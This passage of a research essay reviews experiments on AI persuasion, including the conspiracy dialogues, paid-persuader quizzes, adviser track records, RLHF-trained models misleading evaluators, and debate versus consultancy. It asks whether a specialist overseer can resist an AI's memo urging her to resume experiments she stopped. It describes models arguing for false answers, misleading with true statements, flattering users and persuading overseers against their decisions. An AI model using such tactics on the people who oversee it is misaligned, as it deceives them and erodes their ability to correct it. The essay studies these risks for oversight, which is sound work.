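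The changes in opinion mostly faded. In September 2026, the team surveyed participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the people who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. This decay may be reassuring about political campaigns, but it is less reassuring about the researcher, who would read the memo and decide the same afternoon. If she resumes the experiments, they will use up the computing time even if she no longer finds the memo convincing ten months later.

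### Do the facts do the work?

If information is what persuades people, an AI that has to argue without any should be much less persuasive. The best tests of this come from conversations about conspiracy theories. In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI then argued against it, responding to those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, and the reduction lasted at least two months. That is a large effect for beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence couldn't shift.

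In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,290 Americans and changed one feature at a time. Before the conversation, participants rated their belief at about 82 out of 100 on average.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
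| Participants told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. Without them, the AI made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation instead of about 13, and it mostly told stories and appealed to people's feelings, for instance by asking them to think of the victims of the 9/11 attacks. Telling people about the AI's aim made little difference, so knowing that a memo was written to change her mind may not protect an overseer.

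The brief version is the main evidence against an explanation based purely on volume. It cut the AI's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7, yet belief fell at least as much. The AI kept its evidence and dropped the friendly remarks. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on having the right counterevidence, not on the amount of it.

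This conflicts less with the debater study than it seems to. Suppose the 4.2 points the AI lost when the team constrained it came entirely from going from 37 claims to 12. On a logarithmic scale, going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 should then reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points. The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points, so it would easily have missed a loss of that size. The two studies also counted claims differently and covered different subjects. A reasonable reading of both is that removing the facts makes the AI much less persuasive, while removing a third of them has little effect, especially if the AI chooses which third.

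The researcher would be reading a memo instead of having a conversation, and the evidence is mixed on how much that difference matters. In a second experiment with 903 people, Costello and colleagues found that one message tailored to the person's reasons kept about 79% of the conversation's effect. In the 2025 British study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message, but the message was political and only 200 words long. A two-page memo that answers her stated reason for stopping is more like the tailored message.

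### When the facts point the wrong way

The AI in these experiments argued against beliefs that are mostly false, so the results could mean that people respond to good evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. They asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size between the two effects was not significant. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results.

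Participants thought the AI that promoted the conspiracy theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the AI that argued against it. The truth did have some advantage, since shifts of 40 points or more were more common when the AI argued against the theory (16% of people) than when it promoted it (7%). Costello and colleagues conclude that people can't check whether claims are true during a conversation. This is plausible, because each conversation contained about 35 claims, of which 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable statements bearing on the theory.

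Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left its ability to argue against conspiracies almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory instead. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model raised belief in the conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

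Frequent users of AI were harder to move in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to move. An overseer uses AI daily, so by this measure she should be somewhat more resistant. But that resistance would apply to true claims as well as false ones, so it wouldn't help her tell them apart. People can also end up with truer beliefs without getting better at judging claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) raises this problem for the debunking studies, where it is unclear how much people had improved at telling true from false and how much they were just relying on the chatbot.

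### How many claims can a specialist check?

None of these experiments tested specialists judging claims in their own field, so what follows is inferred from the mechanism. If people are persuaded by claims they can't check, then a specialist who checks claims should be persuaded less. But a large enough number of claims should bring the effect back, because the ones she has no time to check should persuade her much as they would anyone else.

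Suppose the AI's memo contains 37 claims, the average in the debater study, and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all takes a little over six hours. With 12 claims, as in the constrained version, it takes two hours. An expert with one hour can check six claims, which is half of the short memo but only 16% of the long one.

How much those six checks help depends on how the memo is wrong. If 11 of the 37 claims are false, close to the 30% rate in the most persuasive conditions, six random checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. She may then reasonably distrust the whole memo. But suppose the only false claim is the crucial one, that the improvement remains without the suspect questions. Six random checks would find it only 16% of the time. A specialist wouldn't choose at random, though. She would probably check that claim first, because much of the value of her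 expertise is in knowing which claims the conclusion depends on.

Her knowledge also saves time. If she can tell at a glance that 20 of the 37 claims are right, checking the other 17 takes just under three hours. That is still more time than she has, and when judging at a glance she may accept a false claim because it resembles a familiar true one.

Checking a few claims might do very little if it only cancels the influence of those claims. Removing six of the 37 would reduce the persuasive effect by less than one point, according to the logarithmic relationship from the debater study. The real drop is probably larger, because someone who catches a false claim is likely to discount the rest. But it could also be smaller if all six claims turn out to be true, since the checker may then trust the other 31 more than she should.

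The effect on experts would also depend on why more claims persuade more. If people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, a specialist may be less impressed, since she knows how easily a model can produce one. If a long list works because one of its arguments is likely to convince the reader, it may still work on her. She has heard many of the arguments before, but a new one that fits what she knows about training data could be very persuasive, and the AI would need to find only one.

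The example assumes that she can judge the memo by checking each claim separately. This doesn't work against paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A memo could truthfully report that the improvement holds on four test sets and leave out a fifth where it doesn't. All 37 claims would pass, and six hours of checking would make her more confident in a wrong conclusion. To catch the omission, she would have to ask what is missing, which takes knowledge of the field more than time.

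She could ask the AI for only the 12 claims that matter most. Going by the brief version of the conspiracy conversations, the shorter memo might be just as persuasive, but she could check all of it in two hours. The AI would still choose the 12, so she would also need access to the full set of results.

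## Questions with a right answer: true and false arguments compared

The researcher can't check every claim in a long memo, so it matters whether wrong arguments are less convincing than right ones even to a reader who doesn't check. Quiz experiments can test this by measuring the truth advantage, the gap between an AI's success at persuading people of right answers and of wrong ones.

### How far a research dispute resembles a quiz

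The dispute over the filtering experiments, like a quiz question, has a factual answer, and the researcher could settle it with some effort by testing the models on newly written questions.

People may also respond to factual arguments differently from political ones. Jones and colleagues used reasoning questions and measured shifts in confidence of up to 48 points out of 100, while most persuasion studies find 5 to 15. They suspect that people care less about defending a view on a physics puzzle and defer more readily to a detailed explanation. But part of the gap comes from the study's design. The 48-point shift came from conversations in which the adviser always disagreed with the participant, on the question where the participant was least sure. When the adviser disagreed only half the time and participants didn't learn the right answers, the average shift was 23 points.

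A quiz experimenter tells the AI which side to defend, so every wrong argument is deliberate, whereas a system that wrongly recommends resuming a stopped experiment may have made a mistake. Jones and colleagues also picked questions that people tend to get wrong. The 90 students who tried them out averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. A specialist who stops an experiment in her own field is presumably right more often than that. She also has more than two options, since she can ask for another test before she decides.

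### Paid persuaders and a ten-question quiz

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 tried to influence their answers. Each quiz had ten questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question, so almost everyone who chatted with a persuader saw both kinds of argument.

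| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this 43-point gap would exist without any persuasion, since people working alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a gap of 40 points.

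Odds give a fairer comparison. Someone working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of answering correctly. The odds rose to about 4.7 to 1 when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to about 1.2 to 1 when it argued for the wrong one. Claude's influence was about equally strong in both directions, roughly doubling or halving the odds. People still chose the right answer more often than the wrong one, but only because of what they knew at the start.

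Claude's lead over the paid humans was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference may come from the high starting accuracy, which left less room to raise accuracy than to lower it.

A follow-up experiment tested another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones. On the question types that both experiments shared, it was 6.5 points more effective than the paid humans at arguing for wrong answers but no more effective at arguing for right ones. The human results came from the first experiment, so this comparison was not randomized. Both Claude and DeepSeek were better than people at misleading participants, but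 only Claude was clearly better at informing them.

Quiz takers got better at telling Claude's right arguments from its wrong ones as the quiz went on. Compliance with its wrong arguments fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz, while compliance with its right arguments did not fall significantly. As a result, Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start to about four by the tenth question. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

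Liu and colleagues think that catching the AI in an error explains this. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer although Claude argued against it, compliance with Claude's later arguments was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. These quiz takers probably did learn something about the AI. Well-informed people are more likely to have that experience and would probably comply less anyway, but that would also be true of those facing human persuaders, whose compliance barely differed after the same experience (59.1% against 60.0%). The quiz takers learned from questions where they already knew the answer, and the researcher could learn about her system in the same way if the memos sometimes cover topics she knows well enough to spot mistakes.

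The analysis of the chats suggests a reason for Claude's persuasiveness besides the number of claims. Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and people complied more often in chats with more of these words. Once the analysis included several features of the wording together, the amount of text no longer predicted compliance. This analysis was exploratory and counted words without regard to context, and the chats were short, with about 70 words from Claude and 14 from the average human. I would give it less weight than the much larger studies of claim density. Still, a model can easily sound certain whether it is arguing for the right answer or the wrong one.

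### An adviser with a record

The quiz mixed right and wrong advice at random, but an AI system that works with the same person for months builds up a track record. Experiments by Jones and colleagues tested how much that record matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of their answers with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, never, or (in some experiments) half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

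Experiment 1, with 123 students, told participants the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they were unsure about. The switch rate was 95% after an always-right record, 80% after a mixed one and 61% after an always-wrong one, against a chance rate of about 40%. Experiment 2, with 128 students, was the same but gave no feedback, and the switch rate barely varied with the record, at 90%, 88% and 89% respectively.

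Unsure people are easy to persuade, so Experiment 3 used a harder test. The fifth question for each of the 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Half of them talked with the adviser, which argued for the wrong answer, and the other half saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. Fewer than 3% should have switched answers by chance.

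| Adviser's first four answers | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser did slightly better than the always-right one, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.35). Participants probably could not tell how reliable their adviser was, even when it had just argued against the truth four times.

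The 67% is the more worrying figure for an overseer. These people had the right answer, were almost certain of it, and gave it up because an adviser who had been right four times gave them a wrong answer the fifth time. Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record, but not from the first error of one with a good record. An AI system that a company trusts to run experiments will usually have a good record. If its first nine memos are right and the tenth is wrong, the overseer will have the most reason to trust it when reading the tenth.

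It is less clear how much a record of right answers increases trust. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5 and recruited through Prolific, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer. In the fifth conversation, after four right answers, 90% did so, but the rise was not statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis of only the conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong, the rate rose from 74% to 90%. The researchers conclude that trust in these systems starts high, which leaves little to gain, and that people lose it when they see errors.

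Experiment 4 also paired some participants with human advisers. Across all conversations, participants ended on the AI's side 83% of the time and on the human's side 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI: its switch rate was 90% after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. The human advisers' rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain. Human advisers often gave poor reasons for right answers, for instance that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall, which may have lost them the credit they had earned.

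People who learned that the adviser had been wrong could not tell whether its errors were honest or deliberate. In Experiment 1, those with the always-wrong adviser rated the chance that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 and the chance that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The distinction matters to an overseer because she might recheck only one step after an honest error but should doubt the whole report after a deliberate one.

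Self-rated expertise in the question's field did not predict resistance in these experiments, while need for cognition did.

### Truth helps the confident

To measure the truth advantage across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues pooled the 677 conversations with AI advisers in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and its record was unrelated to whether it was now right. Arguments for the right answer succeeded 81% of the time and arguments for the wrong answer 71%. The size of the gap depended on how confident the participant had been. These are the switch rates from their statistical model:

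| Confidence before the conversation | Began right, AI argued for the wrong answer | Began wrong, AI argued for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

Unsure people followed the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Confident people resisted more, and they resisted wrong arguments much more than right ones. This is some evidence that they could tell right arguments from wrong ones and weren't just resisting more in general. A likely explanation is that a confident person's reasons hold up better against the AI's argument when the person is right.

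However, confidence is an unreliable sign of being right. Participants who were at least 90% confident in an answer were wrong 45% of the time, mostly because the researchers had chosen questions where intuition misleads. Even among people who were 90% confident in the right answer, 60% gave it up.

The advantage of true arguments also seems to come from the exchange of arguments, since one-line hints for the right answer had no advantage. In Experiment 3, without feedback, hints for the right answer succeeded 25% of the time and hints for the wrong answer 32%. This may be because a false answer can seem as plausible as a true one until someone has to defend it.

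GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, sometimes failed to defend a false answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its tenth-day size. The answer is day nine, and when the model had to argue for day five, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Across all the AI conversations, it gave up in 8% of those where it defended a falsehood and in one of the 1,467 where it defended the truth. Without the conversations where it gave up, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance, although its link with confidence gets stronger. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, so newer models may be less likely to help people by conceding a false position.

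One line of arithmetic exposes some research errors. But whether leaked test questions explain an improvement usually depends on how much weight several pieces of evidence deserve, and a model can argue for the wrong weighting for a long time without contradicting itself.

The study's design probably makes the truth advantage look larger than it would be in the researcher's case. The advisers said something false in 94% of the conversations where they defended a wrong answer, compared with 7% where they defended a right one, and they almost never misled people with true statements alone. Participants therefore usually had a false statement they could have caught, which a selective but accurate memo wouldn't contain.

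The other feature is that the right answer was also the one the AI would have given if asked directly. Jones and colleagues point out that models may just argue better for the answer they would give anyway. If so, the truth advantage would disappear, or even reverse, when a model is honestly mistaken, which is the most likely kind of error in new research. Results from their human advisers provide a little evidence against this explanation. When arguing for the truth, the advisers succeeded 57% of the time on questions they had got wrong and 55% on questions they had got right.

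### Training on human approval

An AI may also become better at defending wrong answers without anyone asking it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. When people can't see an error, a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one.

The experiment used 150 hours of evaluators' time to measure how accurately people judged a model's answers to questions with a known right answer, before and after such training. After the training, the evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24% on reading comprehension and by 18% on programming problems, which were judged by programmers. This effect appeared with ordinary rewards, whereas earlier work had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit.

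The models are long out of date, so the two percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Later experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues took the more direct approach of instructing models to argue for wrong answers. This shows what a model can do when told, but not what its training makes it do by accident. The large British study of 2025 came closer to the original question, since it selected some AI replies for persuasiveness and found that the more persuasive models were less accurate.

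Developers seem to have since reduced some of their models' habits of pleasing users. On the same questions, Jones and colleagues found flattery in 40% of conversations with GPT-4.5 and 8% with GPT-5. Advisers that flattered people in their first message were more likely to persuade them. Yet the two models made false statements about equally often when defending a wrong answer (97% and 96%), and GPT-5 made more misleading ones. So the 2024 result suggests that human approval is a poor test of correctness when the evaluator can't see the error, even if the evaluator can program.

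### What a second advocate adds

In all the experiments described so far, the target heard only one side. Research on debate tests whether adding an opponent who argues for the other answer helps. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested this with hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories. Human advocates could read the story, while the judge saw only short quotations the advocates chose. Michael and his co-authors describe consultancy, the format with only one advocate, as a worst case of training on human approval, since a knowledgeable party tries to persuade someone who can't see the evidence.

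Judges stated a probability for each answer after every round and could stop whenever they liked. Their score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. A judge who is right at 80% scores −0.32. One more round costs 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to raise that 80% to about 83%. The formula puts a price on the judge's time, which an overseer with an afternoon to decide also has to do.

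Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, whereas the honest debater had missed a helpful argument or passage in 46% of the wrong verdicts in debate. More skilled debaters should therefore make judges more accurate, while more skilled consultants should make them less accurate. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with both formats, possibly because GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

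*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* repeated the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo, picking the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments each time. A tool marked quotations that matched the story word for word, and the judges were told to trust only those. Both formats had a 900-word limit, so consultants couldn't win by writing more. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in debates and 78% in consultancies. Language models acting as judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

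The judges in both experiments began with almost no opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people who already held beliefs about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, and had them judge factual claims about the disease with advice from GPT-4o. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones.

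| Experiment | Advocates | Correct without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |

Debate beat consultancy by about ten points in all three, but the benefit of consultancy itself varied. Judges who knew nothing about a story gained a lot from hearing one side, even though that side was wrong half the time. Judges who already had a view on COVID-19 gained nothing on average from hearing one side.

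The results for judges who disagreed with their consultant show why. Of those who started with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, 51% switched, compared with 75% of those who started with the wrong answer and faced a consultant arguing for the right one. This 24-point truth advantage is larger than the one Jones and colleagues found at 90% confidence. Yet these judges ended up less accurate, because they started with the right answer in 140 sessions and the wrong one in only 83. They lost about 71 right answers and corrected about 62 wrong ones. A specialist who is usually right would also start with the right answer more often, so a one-sided adviser that is wrong half the time could make her less accurate even if she is fairly good at telling right arguments from wrong ones. The calculation would be different for an adviser that is usually right.

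The two studies don't agree well on the effect of confidence. In the COVID-19 consultancies, the least confident judges gave up 41% of their right answers and the most confident gave up 27%. But the most confident judges also corrected fewer of their wrong answers, 42% compared with 54%. The two differences are about the same size, which suggests that confidence made judges more resistant to persuasion in general but hardly any better at telling true arguments from false ones. Jones and colleagues found that confidence increased both resistance and discrimination. The groups in the COVID-19 study were small, and the figures include sessions in which the consultant agreed with the judge, so I would give the reasoning experiments somewhat more weight on this point.

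### Judges who lack information and judges who have expertise

The two story experiments put judges at a disadvantage by design. The judges had not read the text, and general knowledge was of almost no use because the stories were fiction. An overseer's disadvantage is different because she understands the subject, perhaps better than the AI does, but hasn't read everything the AI has read. If an AI runs 300 experiments over a weekend, it has access to the logs, while she sees the results it selected for the memo.

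She is therefore in much the same position as the judges on questions about what the logs contain, so the findings about them are a reasonable guide. A single advocate can hide the relevant passage, and an opponent with access to the same material can point to it. Quotations that a tool has checked against the source would also help her. Her expertise still helps because she knows which result to ask for, whereas a judge who has never seen the story can't know that a particular scene is missing.

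The story experiments are a much weaker guide to questions of interpretation. Suppose the researcher and the AI agree on every number in the logs but disagree about whether an improvement of that size could come from leaked questions. Quotations can't settle this. The advantage goes to whoever reasons better about training data, and the experiments didn't test the effect of a gap in reasoning ability. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* acknowledges that better access to information is only one way a model may be stronger than its overseer.

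Rahman and colleagues come closer to testing experts because their judges brought beliefs of their own to the task, but holding beliefs about a topic is not the same as having expertise in it. Judges who generally agreed with the scientific consensus were correct 63% of the time without a consultant and 56% with one. Those with sceptical views improved from 59% to 64%. Agreeing with the experts about COVID-19 did not help people judge a specific claim about masks. The study does not show whether a virologist would have done as badly, since judges did not have to be virologists.

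People who could read the stories for as long as they wanted got these questions right at least 89% of the time, about the same as the judges of the AI debates. So hearing two advocates could nearly make up for not having read a few thousand words of fiction. But a researcher with access to the logs can check the source herself, which the debate judges could not do. For her, the useful comparison is between judging a debate and spending an hour reading the logs, and none of these experiments made that comparison with specialists.

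## Whether knowing the subject protects against persuasion

A specialist seems likely to be harder to mislead about her own field than a layperson. Psychologists have two accounts of how knowledge affects a person's response to arguments, one in which it protects only against bad arguments and one in which it protects against good ones as well. The researcher who stopped the filtering experiments might spot the flaw in the AI's memo straight away, but she might also be unusually good at thinking of reasons to dismiss a memo that is right.

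### Knowledge as the ability to judge an argument

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking an argument through. People do this when they care about the question and can follow the reasoning, and the quality of the argument mainly determines whether it persuades them. When they don't care or can't follow, they rely on cues that are easy to judge, such as the number of arguments, the speaker's confidence or the speaker's credentials.

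In *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a compulsory exam, either all strong or all weak. Students whom the exam wouldn't affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, whatever the quality. Students who expected to sit the exam agreed more after nine strong arguments than after three, but less after nine weak ones than after three. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of elite debaters, cites this experiment in suggesting that people may take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case.

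Petty and Cacioppo varied how much the students cared, not how much they knew. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, measured people's knowledge by how many beliefs and experiences they could recall about protecting the environment, then gave them a message on the subject. People who could recall little found a longer message more persuasive, while those who could recall a lot responded to the strength of the arguments instead.

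If knowledge works this way, a specialist should respond more to whether the AI's argument is sound and less to how long or confident it is. Specialists would then be better at telling good arguments from bad ones, but not necessarily harder to persuade overall. Suppose laypeople accept half of an AI's arguments, right or wrong, while specialists accept 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, both groups change their minds half the time, so a study that counted only changes of mind would find no difference between them.

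Two results from the AI experiments bear on the model, and neither clearly supports it. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster than those they have thought through. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to question them, so its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. After 5 to 10 months, however, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. The comparison is rough because so little of either effect remained, but it gives no sign that the AI relied more on superficial cues.

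Jones and colleagues expected people to think harder when an adviser had a bad record, which should have given true arguments a larger advantage. In their first experiment, that advantage, measured as a shift in confidence, was instead about 28 points smaller after an always-wrong record than after an always-right one. This is weak evidence against the model behind their prediction, because the result comes from 76 conversations and the switch rates did not differ significantly.

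### Knowledge as a source of counterarguments

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, is the best-known proponent of a less flattering account. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from a trial of a skin cream. In one version, 223 users of the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. Users did worse than non-users, with 75% improving compared with 84%, but the largest number in the table makes the cream look good.

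People with better number skills were more likely to read this table correctly. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. For them, number skills helped mainly when the correct reading suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones. Kahan's explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people accept a tempting answer when they like it and use their skills to check it when they don't.

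This account predicts that the researcher's resistance would be more general, because her knowledge would give her objections to any argument for resuming the experiments, including a correct one.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, objected that people's politics usually go together with their prior beliefs about the facts. Someone with good evidence that handgun bans reduce crime has reason to doubt a table that shows the opposite, whatever their politics. In three studies, they statistically separated the influence of political identity from that of prior factual beliefs. Reasoning ability did not strengthen the influence of political identity, but it fairly consistently strengthened the influence of prior beliefs.

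That version fits the researcher better, since she has beliefs about leaked test questions but no party loyalty about them. It is sensible for her to rely on those beliefs if they are well founded, but she will defend them just as skilfully if they are wrong.

Biek, Wood and Chaiken (1996), in *Working knowledge, cognitive processing, and attitudes*, found that feelings help determine which of the two accounts applies. Knowledgeable people with strong feelings about an issue judged new information in line with their existing views, while those with weaker feelings judged it more even-handedly. The researcher may have strong feelings even about a subject as dry as whether test questions leaked, if she has already defended her decision to her manager.

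The two accounts are hard to tell apart when specialists usually start out right. Suppose a group answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and an AI then argues against every answer. If the specialists reject 80% of all the arguments, they keep 72 right answers and correct two wrong ones, for a total of 74. If they reject 80% of the arguments against their right answers but only 40% of the arguments against their wrong ones, they finish with 78. The totals are close even though only the second group can tell good arguments from bad ones, so a useful experiment needs many cases where the specialist starts out wrong.

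### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics

Before language models, psychologists tested whether specialists see through writing that sounds scientific but adds nothing. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was that people overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also cited brain scans of frontal lobe circuits, which were irrelevant to whether the explanation worked.

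The 81 laypeople rated the explanations from −3 to +3. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 but barely changed their rating of good ones, which went from 0.86 to 0.90. The 22 students on a neuroscience course also gave higher ratings to explanations that included it, both at the start and at the end of the semester. The 48 neuroscience experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

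The experts were right to give the added neuroscience no credit, but they also rated good explanations lower when it was included. That is harder to defend, because those explanations were as sound as before. Perhaps they took the padding as a sign that the writer didn't understand the subject. If the researcher treated the AI's memo the same way, she might reject a correct argument because it came with useless statistics.

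*Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024) pooled 60 experiments and confirmed a small but reliable effect on laypeople. The effect was larger on ratings of how satisfying an explanation was than on ratings of how convincing it was, which makes the original study less alarming as evidence about persuasion. The finding that experts resisted the effect comes from only 48 people.

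In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports to judge the quality of two abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, containing an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense in its new context. About 62% of those with degrees in the humanities and social sciences gave the abstract with the equation the higher rating, compared with 46% of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. If the equation had no influence, the figure would be about 50%.

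The subjects of these abstracts are closer to social science than to engineering, so being able to judge the equation seems to have mattered more than knowing the subject. This is a problem for the researcher even in her own field. She knows how training text gets contaminated, but the AI may support its argument with a statistical method she has never used. She could judge that part as poorly as a layperson would, and being an expert on the rest might make her less likely to ask for help.

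Neither experiment closely resembles a dispute with an AI. The participants rated finished texts and didn't have to give up a decision. The misleading material was also irrelevant by design, so anyone who understood it could see that it added nothing. An AI arguing for a wrong conclusion can write something relevant and plausible but false, and it can reply when the specialist objects.

### Self-rated expertise against an AI adviser

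Participants in the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, on a five-step scale from "none" to "advanced" (a college major or professional experience). Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and 19% were "none".

People who rated their expertise higher were more confident and more often right before the conversations, but they were not significantly more resistant to the AI (P = 0.40 across the three subjects). In one subject, probability, they were slightly easier to persuade (P = 0.036). Three separate tests have about a 14% chance of producing at least one P value below 0.05 by luck, so this is weak evidence that expertise makes people easier to persuade.

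The ratings also seem to have measured little of the knowledge that these questions required. Their coefficient for accuracy is 0.07 in log-odds. If that is the effect of one step on the scale, moving from "none" to "advanced" would raise accuracy from about 49% to 56%. Many of the questions were puzzles with counterintuitive answers, such as whether a floating block of ice raises the water level when it melts. Expertise that barely helps people answer a question probably won't help them much when an AI disputes their answer.

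The analysis may also have hidden a protective effect. If knowledge protects people by making them more confident, comparing only people with equal confidence would remove that protection from the results. Jones and colleagues controlled for initial confidence when they analysed personality, but they list no controls in their description of the expertise analysis. The design of the experiments created a similar problem, because the questions for the conversations depended on each participant's own confidence. In the first two experiments, for example, a physics student and a novice would both defend the answer they felt least sure of.

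But the hidden effect was probably small in this sample. Each unit of expertise was associated with about one more point of confidence out of 100, and ten more points of confidence lowered the log-odds of being persuaded by about 0.20. Four more units of expertise would therefore lower the log-odds by 0.08, cutting a 70% switch rate to about 68%. A professional may be far more confident in her own field than a novice would be, so the effect could be larger for her.

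A more serious limitation is that the result counts how often people switched, whether the argument was right or wrong. Expertise could have made participants reject more wrong arguments and accept more right ones, and these changes would partly cancel out in the average. Jones and colleagues report that the advantage of true arguments grew with confidence, but report no corresponding test for expertise. Their result is therefore decent evidence that studying a subject a little doesn't make people harder to persuade in general, but very weak evidence about whether specialists can tell a good argument from a bad one.

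### Knowledge of a policy issue

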